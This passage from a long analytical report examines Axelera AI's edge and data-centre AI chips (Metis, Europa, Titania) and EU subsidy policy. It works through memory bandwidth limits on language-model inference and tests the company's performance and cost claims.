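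Critics doubt that officials can pick the right companies. The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending, concluded in April 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach its target of 20% of the world chip market by 2030, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7%. It also noted that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the expected funding and had no mandate to coordinate national governments' spending. The report is good evidence that the overall strategy was too small and too scattered for its target, but much weaker evidence about a grant to one design company, because the target depends largely on factories.

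In Axelera's case, officials would not be choosing alone, because private investors led its funding rounds and an IPCEI participant has to risk its own money. These checks make a hopeless project less likely to win aid, but they don't show that a project needs it.

Slow procedures are a more concrete problem. The Dutch ministry warned that the Commission's review could take a year or longer and that the process could be hard for small and medium-sized companies. If the first awards come on schedule, they will arrive about two and a half years after the governments' declaration of November 2024. Axelera expects to bring both Europa and Titania into production within roughly one year. Waiting for a grant before starting its next chip could leave a company a generation behind, but starting early could make it ineligible.

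Subsidising chip design also leaves Europe dependent on foreign manufacturing. A grant to Axelera would not protect production at TSMC and Samsung from a crisis in Taiwan or South Korea. The EU supports chip factories separately. The European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply* reports more than €33 billion of public and private investment in the plants the Commission had approved. Axelera would gain from this only if a European plant offered a manufacturing process suited to its chips, and moving an existing design to another process takes time and money.

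Rival companies can also challenge a Commission approval in the EU courts, and if they win, the government may have to recover the money. An investor counting on an IPCEI grant would therefore carry some legal risk even after Axelera had received it. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *State aid in the shadow of the Chips Act* examines what competitors can do about European chip subsidies and how World Trade Organization rules apply to them.

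## How Axelera's chips work: Metis and Europa

Metis and Europa both use digital in-memory computing (D-IMC), which puts the circuits for multiplying and adding inside the memory that holds a model's weights. This is meant to save energy, because a chip running an AI model can spend far more energy fetching numbers than calculating with them. D-IMC suits the vision models that Axelera started with, but it helps much less with the large language models the company now wants to run.

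### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A chip sends a number along a wire by charging or discharging the wire, and a longer wire needs more charge. Signals inside a multiplier travel a tiny fraction of a millimetre. A number from the other side of the chip travels several millimetres, and one from a separate memory chip also crosses the circuit board. *EIQ NEUTRON* (2025), a paper about another edge AI processor, notes that moving data to and from off-chip memory can use orders of magnitude more energy than the arithmetic.

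Axelera rates Metis at 15 trillion operations per second per watt, or about 0.13 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one multiplication and one addition. Reading a byte from low-power external memory typically takes tens of picojoules. At 40 picojoules, fetching a weight would take about 300 times as much energy as using it once, so using each weight many times per fetch saves energy.

How often a chip can reuse a weight depends on the model. ResNet-50, a common image-recognition model, has about 25.6 million weights and does roughly 4.1 billion multiplications per image. It uses each weight about 160 times per image on average, because it slides the same small filters across the picture. A language model writing for one person uses each weight about once per token, which is a word or piece of a word.

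### Digital in-memory computing, step by step

The main calculation in both kinds of model is matrix-vector multiplication, which combines a table of weights (the matrix) with a list of inputs (the vector). It accounts for 70–90% of all deep learning operations, according to Eleftheriou, in *The Metis AI Platform A technical Deepdive*. Here is a tiny example with three inputs and two outputs:

| | Input A = 3 | Input B = 1 | Input C = 2 |
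|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for output 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights for output 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

Output 1 = (2 × 3) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 8

Output 2 = (1 × 3) + (4 × 1) + (−1 × 2) = 5

A D-IMC array would do this calculation as follows:

1. The chip writes the six weights into the array's memory cells, where they stay.
2. It sends each input to every weight in that input's column, so the 3 goes to both the 2 and the 1 in the first column.
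3. Circuits beside the cells multiply each weight by its input.
4. Adders next to the cells sum the products in each row, giving 8 and 5.
5. Only these two sums leave the array. They go to a vector unit, which handles the steps that are not matrix multiplication, such as replacing negative results with zero.

For the next picture, the chip sends new inputs to the same weights. The saving grows with the size of the array. In an array with 512 rows and 512 columns, 262,144 weights stay in place while 512 inputs go in and 512 sums come out.

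Models are usually too big to fit in the arrays all at once. Each of Metis's four cores has 1 MiB of computing memory, enough for about a million 8-bit weights, so ResNet-50 would fill all four arrays six times over. The chip therefore has to replace the weights as it works through the model. Eleftheriou says it can write new weights without interrupting the calculation. In Europa, each core's array has four banks of memory that share the multipliers, according to xpu.pub's *Axelera’s Europa NPU Hits 629 TOPS in 45 W*. One bank computes while the other three load weights for later.

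Loading weights in advance hides the delay, but the chip still uses energy to move them. For ResNet-50 that energy is modest, because the whole model fits in Metis's 52 MiB of on-chip memory and its weights move only a short distance.

The operations outside the arrays also limit the gain. If matrix multiplication took 90% of a model's running time and the arrays made it instant, the model would run ten times faster, because the other 10% would remain. At 70%, the limit would be 3.3 times. Both chips therefore have separate units for the other operations.

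### Rounding the numbers

Metis stores inputs and weights as INT8, whole numbers from −128 to 127. Multiplying two of them gives a number of up to 16 bits, and adding hundreds of these products requires several more bits. Metis adds them in a 32-bit format, so it loses no precision at this stage.

The loss comes earlier, when software rounds the original weights and inputs to 8 bits. Axelera AI's *The Metis AIPU advantage* reports that ResNet-50 and YOLOv7, a model that finds objects in pictures, stay within 0.17% of their original accuracy after rounding. Some other models lose more accuracy. In tests on an Nvidia graphics card, *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026) found almost no loss for ResNet-50, but MobileNetV3-Small lost 13.8 percentage points with one method of rounding to INT8 and less than one point with another. A customer would therefore need to check its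 own model's accuracy before switching to Metis.

### Analogue chips and GPUs

Analogue in-memory computing also leaves the weights in place, but does the arithmetic with electrical currents, which takes very little energy. It stores each weight as a property of a memory cell, such as its conductance (how easily it conducts electricity), and applies each input as a voltage. The current through the cell is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents flowing into the same wire add up by themselves.

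However, electrical noise, temperature and small differences between cells affect the currents. An analogue version of the example might give 7.9 or 8.2 instead of 8, and a slightly different answer the next time. It also needs converters to turn the currents back into digital numbers. Axelera's digital circuits give exactly 8 every time, but their multipliers and adders take up more space than a wire that sums currents. Moyer says in *Axelera Offers 210 TOPS For The Edge* that Axelera chose all-digital logic to make the design practical to manufacture and able to move to newer chip processes.

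A GPU keeps a model's weights in external memory and copies them through smaller, faster memories to its arithmetic units. It can copy them less often by using each copy for many images or users at once. Its main advantage is that programmers can use its arithmetic units for almost any calculation. D-IMC gives up some of that flexibility to save energy on one very common calculation.

### The two chips compared

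Europa has twice as many cores as Metis, and each is about 47% faster at its peak. Most of the figures below come from Axelera AI's *AI Acceleration Hardware* and *Axelera Announces Europa AIPU, Setting New Industry Benchmark for AI Accelerator Performance* (2025).

| | Metis | Europa |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 12 nanometres | 5 nanometres |
| AI cores | 4 | 8 |
| Peak speed at INT8 | 214 TOPS | 629 TOPS |
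| Number formats for weights | INT8 | INT4, INT8, INT16 |
| On-chip memory | 52 MiB in total | 128 MB shared, plus memory in each core |
| External memory per chip | Up to 16 GB | Up to 64 GB |
| Power | Typically 3.5–9 W | 30–40 W typical, 45 W design limit |

TOPS means trillions of operations per second, counting each multiplication and each addition separately. *11.3 Metis AIPU* (Hager, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a paper for a leading chip-design conference, gives a slightly lower peak for Metis of 209.6 TOPS. The 2% difference doesn't matter in practice and may come from a change in clock speed.

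Europa also has 16 RISC-V vector processors and a video decoder. A security system has to decompress and resize each video frame before an AI model can detect people in it. With Metis, the computer's main processor does much of this work, but Europa can do it on the chip. On paper, the extra circuits make Europa a little less efficient than Metis, but xpu.pub expects them to save power overall. Both chips need a host computer, often with an Intel processor, and its power use offsets part of the saving.

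### Peak speed and typical power

Dividing Metis's 214 TOPS by its typical power may overstate the chip's efficiency. At 4 watts, the bottom of another range that Axelera gives (4–8 W), the result is 53.5 TOPS per watt, more than three times the 15 TOPS per watt that Hager and colleagues report.

The calculation is wrong because the two figures describe different situations. Peak speed assumes that every multiplier is always busy at full clock speed. Typical power is what the chip draws in an ordinary application, when many multipliers are idle or waiting for data. Customers can also slow Metis's clock to save power, which lowers its top speed. At 15 TOPS per watt, running at the full 214 TOPS would take about 14 watts, within the 8–15 W range that Baltieri and Peruzzi list.

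Dividing Europa's TOPS by 45 watts, the heat its cooling system must be able to remove, gives 14 TOPS per watt. This is fairer than dividing by the typical 30 watts, which would give a misleading 21.

Real applications use only part of a chip's peak speed. Axelera says Metis processes up to 3,200 images per second with ResNet-50. At roughly 8.2 billion operations per image, that comes to 26 TOPS, about 12% of the chip's peak. Peak speed is also a poor guide to how the two chips compare. By Axelera's figures, Europa is 4.4 times as fast as Metis on the object-detection model YOLOv8s (2,850 images per second against 653), although its peak speed is only 2.9 times as high.

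### An independent test

Baltieri and Peruzzi, of Covision Lab in Bressanone, Italy, ran twelve vision models on Metis, several competing edge chips and an Nvidia RTX A5000 graphics card. Metis processed 516 images per second with ResNet-50, less than a sixth of Axelera's figure. A card with four Metis chips processed 2,211, while Axelera claims up to 12,800.

They do not explain the gap, but their program may not have kept all four of Metis's cores busy. A single core would reach at most about 800 images per second. Axelera's figure is also an "up to" number, which normally comes from ideal conditions. The speed in a customer's product probably falls between the two figures and depends on how well engineers tune the software.

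| ResNet-50 at INT8 | Rated peak speed | Images per second, as tested | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metis | 214 TOPS | 516 | 8–15 W |
| Hailo-8 | 26 TOPS | 771 | 2.5 W |
| Nvidia RTX A5000 | Up to 222 TFLOPS at 16 bits | 2,844 | 230 W |

The test supports Axelera's case on energy efficiency, at least against the GPU. Based on these power ratings rather than power measured during the test, Metis processed 34–65 images per second per watt and the Nvidia card about 12. The card might do better if it handled several images at once. But Hailo-8, an edge chip with about an eighth of Metis's peak speed, processed about 50% more images than Metis and had a lower power rating.

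Metis's bigger weakness was compatibility. Six of the twelve models failed to compile or run on it, including both that use the transformer design, which is also the basis of large language models. Hailo-8 failed on four, while the Nvidia card and two of the three Qualcomm chips ran all twelve. Baltieri and Peruzzi see these failures as a fundamental limit of specialised chips, though better software could fix at least some of them.

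They could not get a Europa chip to test, so its performance figures come from Axelera. In October 2025 the company said Europa delivered three to five times the performance per watt of leading products in its category. Its product page now gives two to three times, based on Axelera's own tests and competitors' published results.

### The limit on text generation

D-IMC stops helping much when a model is too large for the memory on the chip. An 8-billion-parameter language model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 8 GB, more than 60 times Europa's 128 MB of shared on-chip memory. To write each token, Europa has to read nearly all of those parameters from external memory. That sets an upper limit on its speed for one user:

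tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Europa's memory bandwidth is about 200 GB per second, so the limit is 200 ÷ 8 = 25 tokens per second. This is faster than most people read, but it would feel slow with a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

More computing power would not raise this limit. Each token takes about 16 billion operations, two for every parameter, so generating 25 tokens a second needs only 0.4 TOPS. That is less than 0.1% of Europa's peak, so most of the chip's multipliers would be idle.

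Storing the parameters in INT4, at half a byte each, shrinks the same model to 4 GB and doubles the limit to 50 tokens per second, though the coarser rounding can make the answers worse.

Actual speeds are lower than the formula suggests. At each step the chip also reads the KV cache, the stored results from earlier tokens that let the model use the preceding text. For a typical 8-billion-parameter model, the cache might reach 1.2 GB after 8,000 tokens, which would cut the limit from 25 to about 22. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) argues that bandwidth alone does not determine how fast single-user systems run. For example, a chip loses time starting each operation and waiting for the previous one to finish.

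The formula is useful for checking Axelera's own numbers. The company says Europa produces 53.5 tokens per second with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 3.0 to 3.3 billion out of about 30 billion, depending on how one counts. If Europa stored each parameter in one byte and served one user, it would be reading 160–177 GB per second, or 80–88% of its bandwidth, which would be a very good result.

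On the same page, Axelera also lists 83.4 tokens per second for a card with one Europa chip running a model called "QWEN 30B". If this is the same model, the chip would need at least 250 GB per second of memory bandwidth at one byte per parameter, which is more than it has. The higher figure must come from a different set-up, perhaps with INT4 weights or several users at once. Axelera doesn't state the weight precision or the number of users, so customers should not compare either figure directly with a competitor's.

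### Serving many users at once

A chip can partly get around this limit by generating text for several users at once, which is called batching. It reads each weight once and uses it for a token in every conversation. With ten users, an 8-billion-parameter model on Europa could in theory produce 250 tokens per second in total, though each user would still get at most 25. The gain is limited because the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each conversation.

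Batching almost certainly explains Axelera's highest figure, 4,205 tokens per second for Qwen3-8B on a card with four Europa chips. At one byte per parameter, the chips' combined bandwidth of 800 GB per second is enough to give a single user about 100 tokens per second, so the card must have been serving dozens of conversations at once. That throughput would have needed only about 67 TOPS, less than 3% of the card's peak.

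By the same arithmetic, Europa's energy advantage with large language models is much smaller than the one Metis showed with ResNet-50. The Nvidia A5000, a card from 2021, has 768 GB per second of bandwidth. In theory it could write 96 tokens per second for one user with the 8-billion-parameter model, nearly four times as many as Europa. Going by their power ratings, Europa would still produce about a third more tokens per watt.

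Europa has a clearer advantage in memory capacity, with up to 64 GB against the A5000's 24 GB. Axelera says one chip can run a model with 32 billion parameters. A hospital or factory that wants to keep its data in the building may care more about being able to run a larger model at all than about speed. Titania's design has far more bandwidth.

### Voyager and the cost of switching

Customers use the chips through Axelera's Voyager SDK (software development kit), which supports both Metis and Europa. A developer starts with a model trained in a common tool such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Voyager converts the model's numbers to a format the chip can use, divides the work among the cores and plans when to load each set of weights. The developer also writes a short configuration file for the rest of the application, such as decoding video and resizing frames.

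This software largely determines whether a customer can switch to Axelera. Suppose a manufacturer inspects parts with EfficientNet-B0, one of the models that failed on Metis in the Covision Lab test. It would have to wait for Axelera to support that model, or retrain a different one and check that it caught the same defects. Moyer reported that Metis modules would cost less than $600 each, but weeks of engineering work could cost far more than a small company would save on the hardware.

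Nvidia benefits from this problem. Many developers already use its GPUs and CUDA, the software for programming them, so staying with Nvidia takes no extra work. Axelera has to support a growing number of models with a much smaller staff, and every new design adds work.

AxScript is Axelera's attempt to share that work with its customers. It's a programming language based on Python that gives developers direct control of the chip's cores. They can write an operation that Voyager lacks, or a whole model, and decide how data moves between memory and the arithmetic units. Peddie dates its introduction to September 2026, alongside Europa. Voyager 1.9 followed on 8 October with models that Axelera had built in AxScript and a trial version of AxGraph, a compiler that translates PyTorch models automatically and lets developers fill the gaps with AxScript.

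According to Axelera, one of its engineers used AxScript and AI coding tools to get the language model Qwen3.5 running in a day, a job that would previously have taken several weeks. This result is encouraging, but an Axelera engineer knows the chips much better than a customer would. The company also offers customers an AI coding assistant, Voyager Wingman, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described in July as a web chat and a standalone application.

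Better AI coding tools could weaken Nvidia's advantage by making it easier to move programs from one chip to another, but they would help Axelera's other competitors just as much. A customer that writes a lot of AxScript would also become dependent on Axelera's chips, much as developers who write CUDA programs depend on Nvidia's. Axelera intends AxScript to work on Titania too, which would at least let customers reuse that code on the next generation of chips.

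The Covision Lab results came out before Voyager 1.9. Rerunning the same twelve models would be a simple way to see how much the new software has improved, and an investor could ask for that test before putting money in.

### Europa's delay

Axelera announced Europa on 21 October 2025 and said shipments would begin in the first half of 2026. According to *Axelera brings Europa into enterprise inference* (Peddie, 2026), the company launched the chip commercially on 15 September 2026 and said the product was shipping. That was eleven weeks after the promised period ended. Some customers may have had the chip earlier, since Baltieri and Peruzzi describe it as in early access.

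Metis also seems to have been delayed. Moyer reported that Axelera expected production in the second quarter of 2024, but full production had not begun when the company closed its Series B that June. Delays of this length are common with new chips, but they still cost money. Because Europa launched late, investors had only ten weeks of commercial sales to judge it by when the new funding talks became public.

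## Titania, the data-centre chip in development

Axelera is designing Titania to overcome the memory limit that makes Europa slow with large language models. Each Titania package would read its memory about twelve times as fast as a Europa chip does, and eight packages would work together in one server. Axelera published the design on 12 November 2026 but had not yet sent it for manufacture, so all its performance figures come from simulation.

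The company had wanted to enter high-performance computing for some time. It first considered buying another business, then decided to develop the chip itself, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Axelera AI moves into HPC with Titania* (2026).

### Two chiplets in one package

A Titania package holds two chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon that work together as one processor. ServerNews' *На замену NVIDIA RTX6000* (2026) lists 32 AI cores in each chiplet, with a peak of 39.3 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second) per core. The package's 64 AI cores have a combined peak of about 2,500 TFLOPS. Each chiplet also has 16 RISC-V cores for work other than matrix multiplication.

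| | One Titania package | AX8 server (eight packages) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at FP8 | 2.5 PFLOPS | 20 PFLOPS |
| LPDDR6 memory | 128 GB | 1,024 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.46 TB/s | 19.7 TB/s |
| Power | 400 W limit | 5–6 kW typical |

AX8 is Axelera's reference server, a design for hardware partners to build. Its eight packages use up to 3.2 kW, which leaves 1.8–2.8 kW for the host processors, fans, networking and power-supply losses.

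Chiplets reduce the waste from manufacturing defects. A single defect can ruin a whole chip, so a large chip is more likely to fail than a small one. A simple model gives the share of chips that work:

working share = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

Suppose a factory leaves one defect per 10 cm² of silicon. About 45% of chips with a hypothetical area of 8 cm² would work, compared with 67% of chips half that size. Building the same processor from two tested chiplets of the smaller size would therefore take a third less silicon. Wevolver's *Scaling AI Inference for Europe's HPC Future* points out that designers can also combine chiplets in different numbers without redesigning the whole chip. However, data takes more time and energy to move between chiplets than within a single chip.

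Titania also adds FP8 and FP4, floating-point formats that Metis and Europa lack. A floating-point number uses some of its bits for an exponent, so it can cover a wide range while keeping small values fairly precise. This suits language models, which often contain a few values far larger than the rest. FP4 has only 16 bit patterns, so software normally stores a scale factor for each small group of weights.

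TSMC will make Titania on its 4-nanometre process, according to Sedlák in *Evropa má vlastní AI čip bez drahých pamětí a vodního chlazení*. Samsung makes Europa, so Axelera's engineers have to redo the physical layout of their computing memory for a different factory.

### LPDDR6 instead of HBM

Most leading data-centre AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Each stack has a thousand or more data connections, too many for an ordinary circuit board, so the processor and memory usually sit on a base layer with very fine wiring. TSMC's version of this packaging, CoWoS, is expensive and in short supply.

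LPDDR6 is the latest version of the low-power memory in phones and laptops. It has far fewer connections, so Titania can use a simpler package without CoWoS. Axelera AI says LPDDR6 costs less, uses less power and is readily available.

This choice limits Titania's bandwidth. Microsoft's Maia 300, an inference chip with eight stacks of HBM4, reads 18 TB/s and is rated at 950 W, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Microsoft Maia 300 Accelerator Chip*. Each stack provides 2.25 TB/s, nearly as much as a whole Titania package. Maia 300 has three times Titania's bandwidth per watt of rated power (19 GB/s against 6), even though LPDDR6 may save power in the memory itself.

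Leaving out HBM saves a limited amount of money. Nexithon Technologies' *Axelera's Titania Skips HBM and Liquid Cooling* (2026) cites a projection by the research firm Futurum that HBM will rise from 11.2% of AI accelerator revenue in 2026 to 16.9% in 2027. On that projection, even if memory were free, the average accelerator's price would fall by only about a sixth, plus any saving on packaging.

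Axelera would still depend on the memory industry. The companies that make HBM also make LPDDR, and strong demand for one can reduce the supply of the other. Each AX8 server needs a terabyte of LPDDR6, and the standards body JEDEC published the specification for that memory only in July 2025.

Like Axelera, Qualcomm is putting memory capacity first. The card in its *AI200* has 768 GB, six times as much as one Titania package.

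### Fitting into an ordinary server room

An AX8 server would use fans instead of liquid cooling and take up four units (4U) of a standard rack, about 18 cm. Axelera says two would fit in an older 15 kW rack and five in a 30 kW rack. Five servers drawing 6 kW each would leave no power for a network switch, so a careful operator might install four.

The densest Nvidia systems draw more than 100 kW per rack. Air can't carry away that much heat from such a small space, so these systems use liquid cooling, which requires pipes, pumps and often building work. Manuel Botija, Axelera's head of product, told theCUBE Research that a GPU rack costs at least $1 million and that cost and power keep businesses from owning their equipment (Stevens, 2026, *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware*).

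However, a customer without liquid cooling can already buy an air-cooled GPU server such as Nvidia's DGX B200, which has eight B200 GPUs and draws up to about 14.3 kW. It is a better comparison for the AX8 than a liquid-cooled rack.

| | AX8 (planned) | Nvidia DGX B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1,024 GB | 1,440 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.7 TB/s | About 64 TB/s |
| Power | 5–6 kW typical | Up to 14.3 kW |
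| Memory per kW | 171–205 GB | About 100 GB |
| Bandwidth per kW | 3.3–3.9 TB/s | About 4.5 TB/s |

The AX8 would offer about twice as much memory per kilowatt but somewhat less bandwidth. The comparison slightly favours the AX8 because it uses Axelera's typical power and Nvidia's maximum.

### Capacity and bandwidth in a mixture-of-experts model

Axelera argues that memory capacity matters more than peak bandwidth for large mixture-of-experts models. The server has to store all the parameters, but for one user it reads only a few of them at each step.

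At FP4, or half a byte per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 800 GB and would fit in the AX8's memory with 224 GB to spare. Adding one 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, a common arrangement, increases the model's size to 900 GB. That leaves 124 GB for the users' KV caches, which might not be enough for many long conversations.

Serving many users at once is a harder test. Axelera based its main performance claim on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. The whole model takes up 198.5 GB at FP4, and each token needs 8.5 GB of it. A single user at 180 tokens per second, the speed in Axelera's simulation, would need only 1.5 TB/s, less than a tenth of the AX8's bandwidth.

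With more users, the server has to read more of the model. The model has 512 experts, or groups of parameters, in each of its expert layers and chooses 10 for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference*. Different users' tokens mostly need different experts. If the model chose its experts evenly and independently, the share that the server had to read at each step would be:

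share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 10/512)^number of tokens

The parameter counts imply that about 9 billion parameters work on every token and the other 388 billion belong to the experts. This gives the following bandwidth for reading weights when every user receives 180 tokens per second:

| Users at once | Share of experts read | Weights read per step | Bandwidth needed | With speculative decoding |
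|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8.5 GB | 1.5 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| 10 | 18% | 39 GB | 7.1 TB/s | 6.6 TB/s |
| 40 | 55% | 110 GB | 19.9 TB/s | 11.4 TB/s |
| 100 | 86% | 172 GB | 30.9 TB/s | 11.9 TB/s |

Without speculative decoding, the AX8 reaches its limit at just under 40 users. At 19.66 TB/s, it can read about 109 GB per step, or 55% of the weights. If it used 88% of its bandwidth, the best rate Axelera reports for Europa, the limit would fall to about 32 users. Reading each user's KV cache would lower the limit further.

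Real models use some experts more than others. Popular experts serve several users at once, which reduces the amount of data to read. But if too many popular experts are in the same package, the other seven packages have to wait for it.

Forty simultaneous conversations could be enough for a hospital or a medium-sized company. If one employee in ten were waiting for an answer at any moment, the server could support about 400 people. AI agents would use up the same capacity much faster, because they can generate text all day without pausing for someone to read it.

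### How speculative decoding raises the limit

Speculative decoding lets a model produce several tokens in one step. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all the predictions at once. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own.

The last column of the table assumes that the draft model proposes three tokens per step and that each step produces three tokens on average, including the large model's own. The server then needs 60 steps per second to give each user 180 tokens per second. It can read up to 328 GB per step, which is more than the size of the whole model.

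The benefit depends on the number of users. For ten users it saves very little bandwidth, because the large model has to process four tokens per user at each step, which requires reading many more experts. With 100 users, the server would read almost all the experts either way, so cutting the number of steps by two thirds saves a lot of bandwidth.

Speculative decoding could raise the AX8's limit from about 40 users to several hundred, at which point arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In Axelera's simulation, the model processes 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 it generates. At two operations per active parameter per token, this takes more than 300 billion operations for each token generated. Even at its full 20 PFLOPS, the AX8 could serve only about 350 users at 180 tokens per second each.

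Axelera's argument about capacity is therefore sound for a few dozen users, and for more if speculative decoding works well. Axelera plans to support the technique from the start, but GPUs can use it too, so a fair comparison has to assume that both kinds of chip do.

### The claim of seven times the throughput per watt

Axelera projects that Titania will deliver up to seven times as much throughput per watt as the best data-centre servers available. Nexithon Technologies reports that, for this comparison, Axelera simulated eight Titania cards in August 2026, running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at FP4 and giving each user about 180 tokens per second. Axelera compared the result with September data from InferenceX, a public benchmark of AI hardware, and divided each system's output by its rated power.

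The speed per user strongly affects such a comparison. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs InferenceX, explains that a server can produce more tokens in total by handling more users at once, but each user then waits longer for the next token. According to its *Fastest GPU for Qwen3.5*, Nvidia's B300 led the InferenceX ranking for this model at 50 tokens per second per user, with 15,815 tokens per second per GPU. Axelera chose a speed more than three times as high, at which a GPU can serve fewer users.

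That speed is useful for reasoning models, which may generate 5,000 tokens before answering. This takes 100 seconds at 50 tokens per second but only 28 seconds at 180. But a company that summarises documents overnight would care about total output, for which the sevenfold figure is a poor guide.

The claim also requires GPUs to use their memory very inefficiently. Suppose Axelera's baseline was eight B200 GPUs rated at 1 kW each, and neither system used speculative decoding. With 32 users on 3.2 kW, Titania would serve ten users per kilowatt. A sevenfold advantage would mean that the eight GPUs served only 11 or 12 users in total. By the table's method, they would be using about 12% of their memory bandwidth.

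Such a low figure is possible at high speeds, when GPUs spend much of each step starting operations and exchanging results. If so, better GPU software could remove a large part of Titania's advantage. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's MI355X became up to 19 times faster on this same model in three months. The largest gains probably came from settings that had worked badly at first, but the example shows how quickly GPU performance can improve. Titania's first customers will be comparing it with the GPUs available in 2028.

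When a chip serves many users at lower speeds, arithmetic matters more than memory. Titania's peak FP8 speed is 6.25 PFLOPS per kilowatt, compared with about 4.5 for a B200. With 1.4 times the peak speed per watt, Titania could deliver seven times the throughput in that situation only if GPUs left most of their arithmetic units idle.

### Smaller gains in other simulations

Two other simulations by Axelera, from October 2026, showed a much smaller advantage for Titania. Nexithon Technologies reports that the simulations compared 64 Titania packages in eight servers with 24 GPUs in three servers. Each user received more than 200 tokens per second, and the models again used FP4.

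| Model | Titania, tokens per second per kW | GPUs, tokens per second per kW | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 1,053 | 656 | 1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10,371 | 3,709 | 2.8 |

The comparison is reasonable in terms of power, since eight AX8 servers and three DGX B200s would draw roughly the same amount. For a buyer who wants to run DeepSeek-R1, the 1.6 figure is the better starting point, but it is also uncertain. The advantage would roughly disappear if Titania used 55% of its bandwidth instead of the 88% that Europa achieved.

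NVIDIA reports a measured 58,913 tokens per second for eight B200 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. At 1 kW per GPU, that is about 7,400 tokens per second per kilowatt, eleven times Axelera's GPU baseline. Both results can be true because MLPerf uses different prompts and has no requirement as strict as 200 tokens per second for each user. But a buyer who can accept slower answers would get far more tokens per kilowatt from the GPUs than Axelera's baseline suggests.

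Axelera also says one AX8 is designed to match the speed of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack on DeepSeek-R1, according to Sedlák. This can only plausibly mean the speed a single user sees. The Nvidia rack has 72 GPUs and could serve many more people at that speed.

### The claim of a twentyfold cost advantage

Axelera projects up to 20 times better total cost of ownership, which is harder to believe than its power claim. Total cost of ownership includes the price of the hardware and the cost of electricity, cooling, space and maintenance over the hardware's life.

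Lower power use cannot produce a twentyfold saving by itself. Suppose electricity makes up 15% of the cost of running a GPU server and hardware the rest. If Titania used a seventh of the electricity for each token, electricity would cost 2.1% of the original total. To bring the total down to 5%, Axelera would have to cut the hardware cost per token by a factor of about 30.

A customer that would otherwise rebuild a server room might save that much, particularly if it needed only one small server instead of a GPU rack. A company that already has suitable racks would save much less. Axelera AI says it wants Titania to cost less than a server with Nvidia's RTX 6000, a cheaper GPU without HBM, but it has not announced a price.

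### Futurum's objection and Axelera's reply

Brendan Burke, a research director at Futurum, analysed the design in *Axelera Titania Brings Native FP8 and FP4 to In-Memory Compute*. Nexithon Technologies quotes his main objection, that the proof "still sits in simulations of a chip that has not taped out."

Eleftheriou, Axelera's chief technology officer, said in the company's announcement that customers do not have to trust a simulator, because Europa already uses 88% of its memory bandwidth to generate tokens and Titania builds on the same architecture.

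This evidence is relevant because Titania's advantage depends on using bandwidth well. But the test ran Qwen3-8B, a small model without experts, on one Europa chip and served one user at a time, so it didn't test what a whole AX8 server would have to do. The server would have to move almost a hundred times as much data per second as Europa, whose bandwidth Converge Digest gives as 200 GB/s. It would also have to divide the experts among eight packages, exchange results between them at every step and keep all of them equally busy.

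Axelera could test some of it before Titania exists by running a mixture-of-experts model for many users on several Europa cards. Europa's published speed with Qwen3-30B-A3B is encouraging, but a test with 30 or 40 users would be more informative about Titania.

Chip designers routinely use simulations, and good ones can be accurate. Axelera calibrated its projections with data from the chip's register-transfer-level design, a detailed description in code of how data moves through the circuits in each clock cycle. This makes the projections more credible than an estimate based only on peak figures. They can still miss problems that appear in a finished chip, such as a clock speed below the target or a memory connection that only works reliably at a lower rate.

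Large claims are common among young chip companies. Tensordyne, a Californian and German start-up, said its Napier chip would produce up to 17 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems, Converge Digest reports. Tensordyne has at least taped out its chip, which it announced in June 2026.

### From design to first deliveries

Axelera's target date for Titania's first deployments has hardly changed since it announced the chip. In March 2025, the company was aiming for 2028, according to Tech.eu's *Axelera AI raises €61.6M and unveils high-performance AI chiplet* (2025). In May 2026, Axelera AI (2026) gave the date as "2027/8" in a presentation at a European Space Agency event. The company now plans to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, with cards and first deployments in early 2028.

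A production start in 2027 leaves little time. After tape-out, the factory makes masks, the stencils that transfer the circuit pattern onto silicon, and then takes about three months to process the first wafers. Packaging takes several more weeks. Engineers then test the chip at different temperatures, voltages and speeds, and check it with real software.

If manufacturing and packaging took four months and testing took three, Axelera would have to tape out by the end of February 2027 to start production by the end of September. A serious error would mean changing the design, making new masks and waiting for new wafers, which could easily add five months and push production into 2028. An eleven-week delay, as long as Europa's, would move the start of production to mid-December 2027.

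If the new round moves at the pace of the last one, Axelera would announce it in late May 2027, about three months after that tape-out date. The company would have to pay for the tape-out with money it already had. Investors who waited until summer might be able to see test results from a real chip before committing.

Axelera plans a Titania card for 2028 that can replace its four-chip Europa card without any changes to customers' models. With one Titania package, the new card would have about three times the bandwidth but only 128 GB of memory, half the 256 GB available on a Europa card with the maximum 64 GB per chip. A customer using all 256 GB would need a second Titania card or a smaller version of the model.

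### What it costs to reach volume production

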